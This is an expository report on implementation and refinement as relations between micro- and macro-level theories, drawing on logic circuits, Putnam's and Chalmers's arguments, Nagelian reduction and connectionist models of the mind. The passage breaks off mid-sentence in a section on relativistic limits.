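# Refinement and Implementation: Two Relations Between Micro-Level and Macro-Level Explanations

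## Two descriptions of one system

Scientists and engineers often have two descriptions of the same thing, one in terms of its small parts and one in coarser terms. A running computer can be described as transistors switching on and off, or as a machine adding up a column of figures. A ball in flight can be described as a collection of about 10²⁵ atoms, or as a single object with a position and a speed. In both cases the coarse description is shorter and far easier to use, but it does not fit equally well in both. Anyone who relies on a coarse description in place of a fine one has to know which kind of fit they have.

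Suppose a program contains an instruction to add 7 and 5. A simple machine represents 7 as voltages on four wires (low, high, high, high), which engineers read as the binary number 0111. It represents 5 as 0101. The adding circuit takes in both numbers and, gate by gate, drives its output wires to high, high, low, low, which is 1100, or 12. An engineer could predict those output voltages from the physics of transistors, while a programmer who has never heard of a transistor can predict the 12 exactly. The voltages vary slightly, but the circuit's designers chose one band of voltages to count as high and another to count as low, with a gap between them, so these variations don't change the numbers. The program can also account for overflow. Given 9 and 9, the same adder outputs 2 because 18 needs a fifth wire, and a programming language can define addition on such a machine to wrap around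 this way. As long as the hardware works, the program describes exactly what the machine does.

Now throw a ball at 20 metres per second, at 45 degrees, with no air in the way. Newton's laws put its landing point about 41 metres off, after 2.9 seconds. To get this answer one gives the ball a single position and a single velocity at every instant. In quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at small scales, nothing has both at once. There is always some spread in position, Δx, and some spread in velocity, Δv, and the two obey

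Δx · Δv ≥ ħ / 2m,

where m is the mass and ħ is a very small constant of nature. For a ball of 150 grams, with its position settled to the width of an atom, the velocity spread can be as small as 4 × 10⁻²⁴ metres per second. At that speed the ball would drift a couple of thousandths of a millimetre in the age of the universe. An electron confined to the same width has a velocity spread of nearly 600 kilometres per second, and the Newtonian picture of a particle on a path is useless for it. (Air resistance does much more damage to the 41 metres than quantum mechanics does, but a Newtonian can repair that by adding a force. No extra force repairs the other error.)

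The first pair of descriptions matches exactly because someone designed the circuit to make them match and would call any mismatch a fault. No one designed atoms to follow Newton's laws, which follow from quantum theory as a very good approximation for heavy, slow objects. The states those laws refer to, with both an exact position and an exact velocity, do not strictly exist.

### Levels, states and derivations

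In this comparison, a *theory* is a vocabulary for the states of a system together with laws for how those states change. A *state* is what one must know about the system at one moment, in that vocabulary, for the laws to determine what happens next (or, in quantum theory, the probabilities of what happens next). For a ball under Newton's laws, the state is six numbers, three for position and three for velocity. For a running program, it is the contents of memory plus the machine's place in the list of instructions. A program counts as a theory here because it determines the machine's next state from its current one, as Newton's laws do for the ball.

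The *micro level* is the description in terms of fine-grained parts, and the *macro level* is the description in terms of coarser quantities or entities. These terms are relative. Philosophers of science commonly picture a complex system as a rough hierarchy. *Marr's Three Levels* describes it as one in which the components at each level are composites of the entities one level down. An organism then has biochemical, cellular and psychological descriptions, and the cellular one is macro relative to the biochemical and micro relative to the psychological. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, whose terms are used throughout this subject, also allowed several kinds of description at each level. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), his micro description could be an assembly-language program (a list of the elementary instructions a processor carries out), the differential equations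 of a computer's circuits, or the equations of a neural network. His macro description could be a program in Pascal, a language closer to human notation, or a set of if-then rules for arithmetic.

Comparing two levels requires a *state map*, a rule that assigns a macro state to each micro state within some domain. For example, a state map may include the rule that any voltage in a certain band counts as 1, or that a ball's position is the average position of its atoms. A *derivation* of the macro theory is an argument that starts from the micro laws, adds the state map and some assumptions about the system, and arrives at the macro laws. If the macro laws follow exactly, the micro system implements the macro description. If they follow only approximately, and only under certain conditions, and the argument also explains where they fail, the micro theory refines the macro theory.

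### What a neural network consists of

The two relations became a live issue in psychology because of neural networks, and the parts of a network are simple enough to set out in full. Smolensky describes them as large collections of simple computing elements that work in parallel. Each element, or *unit*, carries a number, its *activation*. Units influence one another through connections, and each connection has a strength, its *weight*, which is also a number. The influence of one unit on another is the activation of the first times the weight between them. In symbols, the activation of unit *j* is

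a_j = f(Σ_i w_ij · a_i),

where the sum runs over all units *i* that feed into *j*, w_ij is the weight from *i* to *j*, and f is some simple fixed function. Say a unit has two inputs, one with activation 1 through a weight of 0.8 and one with activation 0.5 through a weight of −0.4. The sum is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If f is the common rule "keep positive sums, replace negative ones with zero", the unit's activation is 0.6.

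Designers usually arrange units in *layers*. Someone sets the numbers on the input layer to encode, say, a word or an image, and activation passes along the connections to produce numbers on the output layer. The layers between these two are called *hidden* layers, and their units stand for neither the input nor the output. The activations of one layer, written as a list such as (0.6, 0, 1.3), form an *activation vector*. The *inner product* of two vectors, calculated by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results, is a crude but useful measure of their overlap. The vectors (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) have an inner product of zero. A network can easily keep two such patterns apart, while patterns that overlap tend to interfere with each other.

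According to Smolensky, the weights play the role that the program plays in an ordinary computer. In many networks, though, a learning procedure sets the weights, adjusting them a little at a time on sample pairs of inputs and outputs, and nobody specifies what values the hidden units should take. The question of levels arises because one can read off every weight and activation of an artificial network, which is its micro level, but people who study thinking talk about words, concepts and rules. A concept need not have a unit of its own. It may be a pattern spread over hundreds of units, each of which also takes part in many other patterns (a *distributed* representation). It is not obvious from the list of weights whether talk of concepts and rules is an exact macro description of such a network, an approximate one, or a false one.

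### Broadbent's charge and the answer to it

The comparison with physics entered the study of networks through a short debate in a psychology journal. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, of the University of California, San Diego, had proposed a network model of human memory in which each memory is a distributed pattern. The psychologist Donald Broadbent replied with *A question of levels* (1985). By their account, he granted that memory is probably distributed, but argued that this is a fact about physiological implementation, that psychological theory belongs at a higher level, and that psychological experiments therefore have no bearing on whether memory is distributed. If that is right, network models describe only the hardware and do not compete with theories of the mind.

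Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, gave two answers that are somewhat in tension. The first was that Broadbent had left out the middle of the three levels he borrowed from David Marr, a theorist of vision. Marr's levels were what function a system computes and why, what representation and algorithm it uses to compute it, and how the hardware realizes the algorithm. Two algorithms for sorting a list may give identical results while one takes vastly longer than the other as the list grows. Psychologists measure differences of this kind, such as how long a task takes, which problems are hard, and how performance decays under noise. So a network model of memory belongs at the middle level, where it competes with older models like John Morton's logogen model, in which each word has its own detector that collects evidence for that word. Even when two models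 predict the same data, that alone does not make one an implementation of the other.

In their second answer, they conceded that Broadbent was "partly right", since their model did seem to be at a lower level than Morton's in some sense that Marr's scheme leaves out. Many colleagues took this to mean that Morton's model was like a program in Pascal and the network was like the assembly code that a compiler (the program that translates one language into the other) produces from it. On that view, there is nothing wrong with networks, but there is not much point in them either, because one can write the same thing more briefly in Pascal.

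Rumelhart and McClelland called this analogy "very misleading". Pascal and assembly code are certain to match exactly only when a compiler produced the assembly code from the Pascal. Most possible assembly programs are not the output of any Pascal compiler, and a program written directly in assembly code may have no exact Pascal equivalent. Natural systems were presumably not compiled from a higher-level program. A higher-level language may still describe a piece of assembly code roughly, and the description may be useful, but nothing makes it exact.

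They replaced the programming analogy with the one from physics. A model like Morton's is a macroscopic account, comparable to Newtonian mechanics, and theirs is a more microscopic one, comparable to quantum field theory. The Newtonian theory is often much simpler to compute with because it treats objects as wholes and ignores most of their internal structure. It breaks down in some situations, but "in physics, we understand just when the macro theory will fail", so we can trust it the rest of the time. They gave a psychological example of such a failure. Experiments on repeated words had led Morton's supporters towards several detectors per word, such as separate ones for seen and heard words. One then has to decide whether a word has one detector or three, "or are there perhaps two and a half?" This question doesn't arise in a distributed model, because what looks like a detector is a pattern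 that many units produce together, and the pattern can be partly present.

The following year the passage reappeared in the first volume of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the book that made such networks famous. In its fourth chapter, *PDP Models and General Issues in Cognitive Science*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) widened the claim. "Quantum field theory" became "quantum theory", the Newtonian side of the comparison now covered "conventional symbol processing models" in general, and the half detector became a "partial" rule. They added that we know exact higher-level descriptions from machines whose makers designed the higher level to give the right answers. A higher-level description of natural intelligence "can't, we suspect, be right" in the same exact way.

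"We suspect" is the right strength for the claim, because the argument about compilers only removes a guarantee. Learning or evolution might still happen to produce a network that some symbolic program describes exactly, and the 1986 chapter itself contains a network that comes close to a conventional program, Geoffrey Hinton's scheme for recognizing a rotated letter. One set of units detects strokes as they fall on the eye, a second set detects strokes in upright position, and for each possible rotation a special unit switches on the connections from the first set to the second. This is the standard two-step procedure of turning the letter upright and then recognizing it, and the chapter admits that the example may seem to concede the point. It replies that the network can also do something the step-by-step program cannot. When the rotation is unknown, the program tries one rotation after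 another, whereas the network partly activates all of them and settles on the rotation and the letter together.

The analogy as they stated it has a further weakness. They wrote that the two physical theories make "precisely the same predictions" over much of their range. As the thrown ball shows, the predictions differ by an amount that is too small to matter and that physicists can calculate. In 1985 nobody had a comparable calculation for Morton's model, which would have meant deriving it from a distributed network with a stated error and stated conditions. The physics analogy therefore described what a good relation between symbolic models and networks would look like, but later work would have to determine whether that relation held.

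### Two meanings of "refinement"

Footnotes in the 1985 reply and in the chapter credit the physics analogy to Smolensky. He also supplied the word "refinement". His 1988 article was published with many commentaries, and in his response to them he laid out the possible relations between a micro description, μ, and a macro description, M. One is implementation, and another is no systematic relation at all. For the third, where the laws of M follow approximately from those of μ, he wrote "Let us call this relationship between μ and M refinement". He presents it as a label and cites no earlier use, though he says that the surrounding discussion expands on one by Steven Pinker and Alan Prince. He thought that neural networks refine symbolic theories of the mind and do not implement them.

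Computer scientists use the word "refinement" differently. A specification sets out what a system may do, and a more detailed design *refines* the specification if the specification allows everything the design can do. Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport's 1991 paper on the existence of refinement mappings is a standard reference. A refinement mapping takes each state of the detailed system to a state of the specification, so that every step of the detailed system becomes either a permitted step of the specification or no step at all. In this usage a correct implementation refines its specification without any approximation, whereas in Smolensky's usage refinement is the relation that holds when the macro description is only approximately true of the system. In both usages, the detailed description refines the coarse one. This report uses the word in Smolensky's sense throughout, and says "implementation"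 where computer scientists would normally expect "refinement".

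## Implementation: when the lower level carries out the higher-level description exactly

Write x for a micro state of a system, and T(x) for the micro state that the micro laws put one step after it. Write s for a macro state, and F(s) for the macro state that the macro laws put next. The state map h assigns a macro state h(x) to every micro state x in its domain. The micro system implements the macro description if

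h(T(x)) = F(h(x))

for every x in the domain. To get the left-hand side, one lets the micro system take its step and then reads off the macro state. To get the right-hand side, one reads off the macro state at the start and applies the macro rule to it. The condition is that the results are always the same. As a picture, it is a square:

```
macro     h(x)  ----- F ----->  F(h(x)) = h(T(x))
           ^                        ^
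           | h                      | h
           |                        |
micro      x    ----- T ----->     T(x)
```

Mathematicians say that the square *commutes* if going up and then across from the bottom left corner always leads to the same place as going across and then up. *When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) bases its account of computers on this square. It puts the physical object itself along the bottom, so going up means representing a thing by a symbol. With a micro description along the bottom instead, h is an ordinary mathematical function.

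A state map usually groups many micro states together, and the condition limits which ones it may group. If x and y both count as s, then T(x) and T(y) must both count as F(s), so any difference between x and y that h ignores must never affect later macro states. As long as T never leads out of the domain, the match also stays exact over many steps. Applying the condition twice gives h(T(T(x))) = F(h(T(x))) = F(F(h(x))), and so on for any number of steps.

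In *When does a control system compute?* (2026), Horsman, Stepney and colleagues require only that the two routes agree to within some error ε. When ε is above zero, this is the approximate condition that refinement uses. But digital circuits reach an error of zero, and a single logic gate is enough to show how.

### A logic inverter

An inverter turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. In an inverter with the usual voltage limits of TTL, a family of chips, any voltage below 0.8 V counts as 0, any voltage above 2.0 V counts as 1, and voltages in between count as neither. The manufacturer guarantees that the output settles above 2.4 V when the input counts as 0, and below 0.4 V when the input counts as 1.

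The macro rule is F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 0. We can check the square by starting with any input below 0.8 V. If we go up and then across, we count the input as 0, and the rule gives 1. If we go across and then up, the circuit produces more than 2.4 V, which counts as 1 because it is above 2.0 V. An input above 2.0 V gives 0 by both routes. Inputs of 0.1 V and 0.7 V might produce outputs of 3.4 V and 2.6 V, and the rule is correct for both.

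The limits are stricter for outputs than for inputs because wires pick up interference. Suppose one inverter puts out 0.3 V and interference on the wire adds 0.35 V. The next inverter receives 0.65 V, which still counts as 0, and puts out 2.7 V. Interference on the next wire takes away 0.3 V, so a third inverter receives 2.4 V, which counts as 1, and puts out 0.2 V. Each gate restores the signal instead of passing the error on, so interference of less than 0.4 V per wire does no harm however long the chain is. In a chain of devices that only copied their input voltage, an extra 0.02 V at each of 100 stages would add up to 2 V, enough to turn a 0 into a 1.

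A circuit has to amplify a signal to restore it. As the input rises from 0.8 V to 2.0 V, the output must fall from at least 2.4 V to at most 0.4 V. The output therefore changes by at least 2.0 V while the input changes by 1.2 V, which is at least 1.67 times as much.

Some inputs in the gap also produce outputs in the gap, which neither 0 nor 1 describes, because a voltage that falls smoothly from 2.4 V to 0.4 V passes through every value in between. Designers keep these cases out of the domain by having later circuits read the voltage only at the tick of a clock, when it has had time to settle. One macro step is one tick. The supply voltage and the temperature must also stay within limits. So an implementation has a domain of validity, as Newtonian mechanics does, but inside that domain the macro rule has no error.

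The designer chooses which voltage band counts as 1, and that choice can change what a circuit implements. For example, a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high computes AND if high counts as 1. If high counts as 0, the same gate computes OR, because its output is 0 only when both inputs are 0. Since changing the map can turn AND into OR, perhaps a sufficiently contrived map could make any physical system implement any computation.

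### Putnam's argument that everything implements everything

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun, say from 10 degrees to 11, 12 and 13. Let 10 and 12 count as 0, and let 11 and 13 count as 1. The rock then goes through 0, 1, 0, 1, the same sequence as an inverter whose output feeds back into its input.

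Hilary Putnam turned this sort of trick into a general argument in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). A *finite automaton* is an abstract machine with a finite list of states and a rule for which state follows which. Putnam claimed that every ordinary open system, meaning one exposed to outside influences, implements every finite automaton. In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers sets out the construction before attacking it. The example is a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B. The rock never repeats a total physical state, because radiation and gravity from some natural clock always reach it. The total states it passes through in the first minute form a group s₁, those in the next minute form s₂, and so on up to s₇. These groups do not overlap, because no state recurs. If s₁, s₃, s₅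 and s₇ count as A and the rest count as B, the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. For any other automaton, one lists the states it would go through and assigns the minutes to match.

If Putnam is right, the table a chip lies on implements the chip's program just as the chip does, so calling something an implementation is uninformative. He was arguing against the theory that to have a mind is to implement the right automaton, which, combined with his result, would imply that every rock has a mind.

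Chalmers replied that the condition must hold for states that did not occur as well as for those that did. Had the rock's surroundings been slightly different at 12:03, it might have ended up in a total state that belongs to none of the seven groups, and Putnam has not shown what would happen next. The automaton may also have states C and D that this run never reaches, and his map gives them no physical counterpart. Putnam has matched only what Chalmers calls a *trace*, the record of one run. The adding circuit, by contrast, would have output 2 if someone had fed it 9 and 9 instead of 7 and 5. Researchers who test a network for causal abstraction deliberately put it into states that the original run did not reach.

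Chalmers himself showed why this reply is not sufficient. Suppose the rock contains a *clock*, a part that reliably goes through a fixed series of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, a part that stays in whatever state it is put in. Radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and marks on the surface as the dial. We can write the rock's states as [i, j], where i is the clock's state and j is the dial's. Let [1,1], [2,1], [3,1] and so on count as the automaton's run from its starting state. If some state C never comes up in that run, let [1,2] count as C, and [2,2], [3,2] and so on as the states that follow C. Repeat this with new dial settings until every state of the automaton is covered. Every transition now holds reliably, including those that never happen.

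Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs have too little structure to be worth implementing. Adding inputs only partly solves this, because a system with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs implements every automaton that has the same input-output behaviour. For example, one device might output zero for every number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If the first device has a dial and a complete record of its inputs, it implements the prime tester by this definition. Chalmers called the result "quite counterintuitive".

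His remedy was to require each part of the macro state to correspond to its own physical region. A program's state is a list of memory cells, each with its own value, so each cell needs its own region. The rules must also hold for every combination of values. In the adding circuit, one can leave the wires for 7 alone, reset the wires for 5 to represent 3, and get 10. A contrived map fails under such recombination unless each region records the whole previous state, including every region's record. With three regions, each record then triples in length at each step. After 100 steps it is about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length, which no physical system could hold.

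Chalmers acknowledged two remaining problems. First, his definition still counts those impossibly large systems as implementations, even though nobody will ever encounter one. He could only suggest that each macro rule should rest on a single uniform mechanism. Second, the requirement of separate regions is too strict for ordinary computers with virtual memory, which move a cell's contents from place to place and track them with pointers.

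*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) set aside Putnam's full conclusion and defended a weaker one, that over a finite stretch of time every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program. Chalmers had already largely granted this. It is hard to say whether a trace could be enough for a mind, but it is clearly not enough for anyone who wants to use the macro description. Putnam has to work out the automaton's run before he can decide which minutes count as A, so he can never learn anything about the run from the rock. Jack Copeland made a related objection in 1996. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that a legitimate map has to stay fixed while the system runs, whereas Putnam's is made afterward.

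Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed in 2024 that every physical state that counts as s must also be exactly as informative about the rest of the computation as s itself. The warming rock fails this test because a temperature of 12 degrees reveals that this is the second 0 in the series. The inverter seems to pass, because knowing that the input is 0.3 V rather than 0.6 V does not help anyone predict the coming 0s and 1s. Philosophers have not settled on a definition, and Kersten (2026), in *Neal G. Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini’s The Physical Signature of Computation*, still describes the line between laptops and rocks as harder to justify than one might expect. For practical purposes, a state map is suitable if it can be fixed before the run, covers every macro state and transition, and matches parts with parts.

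### Faults, rounding and emulators

Suppose a chip performs a billion operations a second and gets one in 10¹⁵ wrong, perhaps because a stray particle has flipped a voltage. It then makes a mistake about every twelve days. If the domain includes everything that can happen to the chip, the square does not commute, and strictly speaking the chip does not implement its program. We can make the claim true by narrowing the domain, but we must state the restriction in physical terms, such as a range of supply voltages and the absence of particle strikes. If we could simply exclude every case that departs from the program, the rock would implement it too.

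Engineers can make such mistakes much rarer by a method that resembles what gates do with voltages. They run three copies of a circuit and take the majority answer. If each copy fails once in a million operations, independently of the others, two of them fail together only about three times in 10¹² operations. (The circuit that counts the votes has to work too.)

Accounts of computation also differ on what counts as a mistake. Suppose a computer programmed to compute a function f gives a different output. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts that define computation by causal structure alone imply that the machine has correctly computed some other function g. On the *mechanistic* account, which defines a computer as a mechanism whose parts have functions to perform, the machine has failed to compute f. Engineers talk this way too, but their standard comes from the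 chip's designer, not from the square. The hidden units of a trained network have no such standard, so when they depart from a proposed rule, we need a further argument to show that the network malfunctioned rather than that the rule was wrong.

Rounding errors occur even when the hardware works perfectly. Most computers store fractions in *floating point*, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The common 64-bit format has 53 significant binary digits. One tenth has no finite binary expansion, so the machine stores the nearest number it can, and 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004. Adding 1 to 10¹⁶ gives 10¹⁶, because the next number the format can hold is 10¹⁶ + 2. Subtracting 10¹⁶ from that result gives 0, whereas exact arithmetic would give 1.

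No choice of state map can fix this. Sixty-four binary digits have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible patterns, but there are infinitely many real numbers, so most real numbers would have no physical state to represent them. Adding any finite amount of memory wouldn't help. However, the chip does exactly implement floating-point arithmetic as defined by the engineering standard IEEE 754. By default, each basic operation returns the storable number closest to the true result, with a rule for ties, so a programmer who knows the standard can predict the 4 at the end of 0.30000000000000004.

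Floating-point arithmetic in turn refines real arithmetic. For results that are neither too large nor too small for the format, one operation on stored numbers is off by at most one part in 2⁵³ (about 9 × 10¹⁵). The rounding rule also explains when larger relative errors can arise, for example when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers that earlier steps have already rounded. The same chip, running the same program, therefore implements floating-point arithmetic while its micro theory refines real arithmetic, so whether it "implements arithmetic" depends on which arithmetic is meant.

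An *emulator* is a program that makes one machine behave like another. For instance, it can let a modern laptop run a game written for a 1980s console. The console's registers (the few numbers its processor works on directly) become entries in the laptop's memory, where the state map reads them. One console instruction may take dozens of laptop instructions, and halfway through them the entries may not match any state of the console. The square must therefore relate the two machines' states only when the emulator has finished a console instruction. If T covers everything the laptop does between two such moments, the condition is the same as before.

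Implementations stack. Let h₁ map the laptop's voltages to the contents of its memory, with F as the rule for one complete cycle of the emulator, and let h₂ map the memory to the state of the console, with G as the console's own rule. If both squares commute, then

h₂(h₁(T(x))) = h₂(F(h₁(x))) = G(h₂(h₁(x))),

so the voltages implement the console. Chalmers allows for this when he says that a system can implement a program indirectly, by implementing another program that implements it. He also suggests handling virtual memory in two stages of this kind. Piccinini, in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, has a name for the layer that the emulator supplies. He calls the organized set of computing components on which algorithms run, such as a processor and its memory, the *architecture*, and he places it between algorithm and hardware, a level missing from Marr's three.

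The laptop may run the emulated game at the wrong speed and still implement the macro description exactly, if that description lists only the console's states and their order. If the description also specifies how many microseconds each instruction takes, and the game uses those delays to time its sound, an emulator that ignores timing does not implement it. Implementation preserves only what the macro description includes, so it may not preserve the response times that psychologists measure.

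### Working at the macro level alone

An experimenter testing a theory has to follow both routes round the square and compare the results. Horsman and colleagues point out that one route is enough once there is good reason to trust that the square commutes. A programmer can predict what a machine will do by working along the top. Someone who wants the product of two long numbers can go along the bottom, by entering the numbers, running the machine and reading off the answer. Horsman and colleagues define physical computing as this use of a physical system to find the result of an abstract process.

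Because agreement at one step carries over to any number of steps, a programmer can reason about the billionth step as confidently as about the first. The programmer can also move the program to a chip made of different parts, and everything proved about the program remains true as long as the new chip implements the same instructions. But the programmer can't use the macro rules to predict how hot the chip will run, how long it will last, what it will do when the supply voltage drops, or when the hardware is about to leave the domain where those rules hold.

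According to Horsman and colleagues, when the two routes disagree, a scientist corrects the abstract model, whereas a computer engineer corrects the physical system. For example, if a computer gives 13 for 7 plus 5, its user has the machine repaired and keeps using the rules of addition.

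## Refinement: when the higher-level theory can be derived only approximately

A physicist can't send atoms back for repair, and in most of science the two routes round the square end in slightly different places. A weaker condition allows for this. Write Tᵗ(x) for the micro state t steps after x, and Fᵗ(s) for the macro state t steps after s. The macro description fits the system to within a tolerance ε if

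|h(Tᵗ(x)) − Fᵗ(h(x))| ≤ ε

for every micro state x in a domain D and every t up to a limit t_max. The bars stand for the distance between two macro states, which might be in metres or in per cent. Someone who claims that Newton's laws describe a ball has not claimed much until they add how closely, for which balls, and for how long.

Rosaler (2018), in *The Geometry of Reduction*, uses a condition of this kind for theories in physics and takes the tolerance from experiment. Suppose measurements show that Newton's laws predict where a ball lands to within a centimetre. A micro theory that is at least as accurate is also right to within a centimetre, so the two predictions can differ by at most two centimetres. Experiment also sets the time limit. Saturn's moon Hyperion moves chaotically, and the classical equations predict its motion only for a limited time, so a quantum description has to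 agree with them only for that long. Once the system leaves D and the predictions diverge, Rosaler requires the micro theory's prediction to be more accurate. The formal definition in *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) also requires a fixed state map, as Copeland did for computers, so that nobody can adjust the map to cancel accumulated error.

The time limit matters because approximate agreement at one step doesn't guarantee equally good agreement later. Suppose the two routes differ by at most e after a single step, and the macro rule multiplies the distance between two macro states by at most r. If dₙ is the error after n steps, then

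dₙ₊₁ ≤ r · dₙ + e.

If e is one millionth and r is 1, the error can grow to a thousandth after 1,000 steps. If r is 2, the error can pass 1 after only 20 steps. If r is one half, the error never exceeds two millionths.

A description can meet the weaker condition without any refinement. Someone could fit a flexible curve to a year of measurements and match every one without knowing whether the curve will match next week's. Refinement also needs an argument from the micro laws showing why the error stays small inside D and where it grows.

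### Radioactive decay

Iodine-131 has a half-life of about eight days. According to the macro law, a sample of N atoms shrinks smoothly to N · 2⁻ᵐ atoms after m half-lives. According to the micro theory, each intact atom has a one-in-two chance of decaying during the next half-life, regardless of its age and what the other atoms do. The state map takes each micro state to the number of intact atoms in it.

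For a sample of 100 atoms, the law gives 50 after eight days. The actual number behaves like the number of heads in 100 coin tosses. For N tosses, the average is N/2 and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √N/2, so the relative spread is 1/√N. For 100 atoms this is 10%, and about 73% of such samples would end up with between 45 and 55 atoms. For 10²⁰ atoms, which weigh about 22 milligrams, the relative spread is one part in ten billion. Larger deviations are possible but very unlikely, so with a random micro theory the condition has to hold with high probability instead of always. Rosaler suggests the same change.

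The micro theory also gives the spread at later times. An atom survives m half-lives with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which leads to a relative spread of

√((2ᵐ − 1) / N).

For the 22-milligram sample this is still only about 1% after 53 half-lives, or fourteen months, when roughly 11,000 atoms remain. Anyone who accepts a typical error of 1% can therefore use the law on this sample until then. After 60 half-lives about 87 atoms are left and the spread is more than 10%. After 70, the smooth law gives 0.085 of an atom, while the real sample most likely has none. The calculation also depends on the atoms decaying independently. In a large enough lump of uranium-235 they do not, because neutrons from one splitting nucleus split others, and the uranium disappears far faster than its half-life implies.

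The smooth law describes a steady decline that appears only when we count a great many atoms together. A single atom is intact until it decays, and nothing inside it shrinks by half in eight days. An atom that has lasted a year is just as likely to last another eight days as one that formed this morning.

### Nagel's deductions and the objections to them

Philosophers usually call the relation between such theories *reduction* and say that the macro theory reduces to the micro theory. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Nagel analysed reduction as logical deduction. On his account, if the macro laws contain a term that the micro theory lacks, some assumption must link it to the micro theory's terms (*connectability*). The macro laws must then follow from the micro laws and these assumptions (*derivability*).

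His example was the gas law, which Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, works through in detail. Treat a gas as n tiny elastic balls that obey Newton's laws and move equally in all directions. The force of their impacts on the walls then gives

pV = (2/3) · n · E,

where p is the pressure, V the volume and E the average energy of motion of a molecule. Temperature does not appear, because mechanics has no such term. The linking assumption, or *bridge law*, is that the temperature T equals 2E/3k, where k is a constant of nature. Substituting this gives pV = nkT, the law that chemists had found by experiment.

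Nagel denied that the bridge law follows from the meaning of "temperature". People who say that milk is at 10 degrees are not talking about molecules, and many have never heard of them. He thought that the bridge law could be either a convention or a factual hypothesis, depending on how one sets out the theory. He also saw that deduction alone is too easy, since anyone can pick premises from which the desired law follows, so the premises need evidence of their own. Putnam's rock example shows that state maps have the same weakness, since one can also construct them to give the desired result.

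The derivation is exact only for an imaginary gas. Real molecules take up space and attract one another, and the law fails near the temperature at which a gas turns liquid. Even in the imaginary gas, the pressure is an average. Tešić describes a piston between two gases that keeps moving slightly because the molecules do not push on it steadily.

Paul Feyerabend objected in 1962 that even the standard examples of reduction are not strict deductions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intertheory Relations in Physics* illustrates this with Galileo's law of falling bodies, which Nagel had considered an easy case. Galileo's law makes the acceleration of a falling body constant, but in Newton's theory it depends on the distance from the centre of the Earth. The two contradict each other, so Newton's theory cannot entail Galileo's law if it is consistent. The difference is tiny near the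 ground. At the top of a 100-metre tower, gravity is weaker than at the ground by three parts in 100,000, and a stone dropped from there (with no air) takes about 60 microseconds longer to fall than the 4.5 seconds Galileo's law gives. At a height of 400 kilometres, gravity is 11% weaker.

In 1970 Nagel replied that a deduction can include approximations among its assumptions. This preserves the deductive form of his account but leaves open how good the approximation has to be.

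A second objection was that words change their meaning from one theory to the next. Thomas Kuhn argued that the laws derived from relativity are not really Newton's, because words such as "mass" refer to different things in the two theories. Newton's mass is conserved, while Einstein's can turn into energy. *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory* (2004) quotes Kuhn's argument and answers that in relativity, too, an object has a single mass, which is the same for every observer. According to *Relativistic frameworks and the case for (or against) incommensurability* (2018), arguing about mass cannot settle the matter.

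Nagel had already dealt with a similar problem about temperature. If a physicist redefines "temperature" as average molecular energy, mechanics implies only a sentence that looks like the gas law. To derive the gas law itself, the physicist also needs the hypothesis that a gas with a given temperature in the old sense has the matching temperature in the new sense. A state map can provide the same kind of link for "mass". The word can mean different things in the two theories, as long as the map specifies which relativistic quantity to compare with Newton's mass and the predictions agree within the tolerance.

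### Deriving a corrected theory

One response to Feyerabend is to give up derivation. In 1956 John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim had proposed that a new theory reduces an old one if it explains every observation the old one explained and is more systematic. By this standard, the oxygen theory of combustion reduces the phlogiston theory, in which burning things release a special substance. But the oxygen theory does not justify continuing to calculate with phlogiston. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the proposal requires no link between the structures of the two theories, so it gives no reason to keep trusting the old one under any conditions.

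Kenneth Schaffner kept the derivation and changed its conclusion. In his 1967 account, one derives a corrected version of the old theory. For falling bodies near the ground, Newton's theory gives an acceleration of about

g · (1 − 2y/R),

where g is the acceleration at ground level, y the height and R the radius of the Earth. This does not contradict Newton, because it is simply Newton's result with negligible terms left out. If y/R is small enough to ignore, Galileo's law is a good substitute. Schaffner required the corrected theory to make more accurate predictions in almost all cases, to indicate why the old theory was wrong, and to explain why it nevertheless worked as well as it did. Of the philosophical accounts, his comes closest to refinement.

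He also required a "strong analogy" between the corrected theory and the old one, which critics found too vague. Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defended a version of the account and argued that its alleged difficulties are either not real or are philosophical questions that do not refute it. In their version, as Tešić describes it, one adds assumptions about the particular system to the micro theory, uses bridge laws to replace micro terms with macro ones, and then shows that the resulting corrected theory is strongly analogous to the old one. The assumptions must use the micro theory's concepts and must not entail the macro theory by themselves. For the analogy to be strong, the corrected theory must share the old theory's essential terms and be at least as accurate.

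This still sets no limit on how far the two theories may differ, so it can't replace ε, D and t_max. Dizadji-Bahmani and colleagues also regard explanation as welcome but not essential. For them, reduction mainly serves to show that two theories are consistent and to let evidence for one count as evidence for the other. But a refinement has to include Schaffner's explanation of why the old theory worked and why it was wrong.

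### What a limit shows

Thomas Nickles argued in 1973 that people use the word "reduction" for two relations. One is Nagel's, in which a theory explains another theory about the same phenomena at a different level, as molecular theory explains the gas laws. The other typically holds between a theory and its successor, and consists in recovering the old theory by a mathematical operation such as taking a limit. The direction of the word changes as well. Philosophers say that Newton's mechanics reduces to relativity, while physicists say that relativity reduces to Newton's mechanics at low speeds. ("Refines" has only one direction, so it avoids this confusion.)

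In relativity the momentum of a body is its Newtonian momentum, mass times velocity, multiplied by

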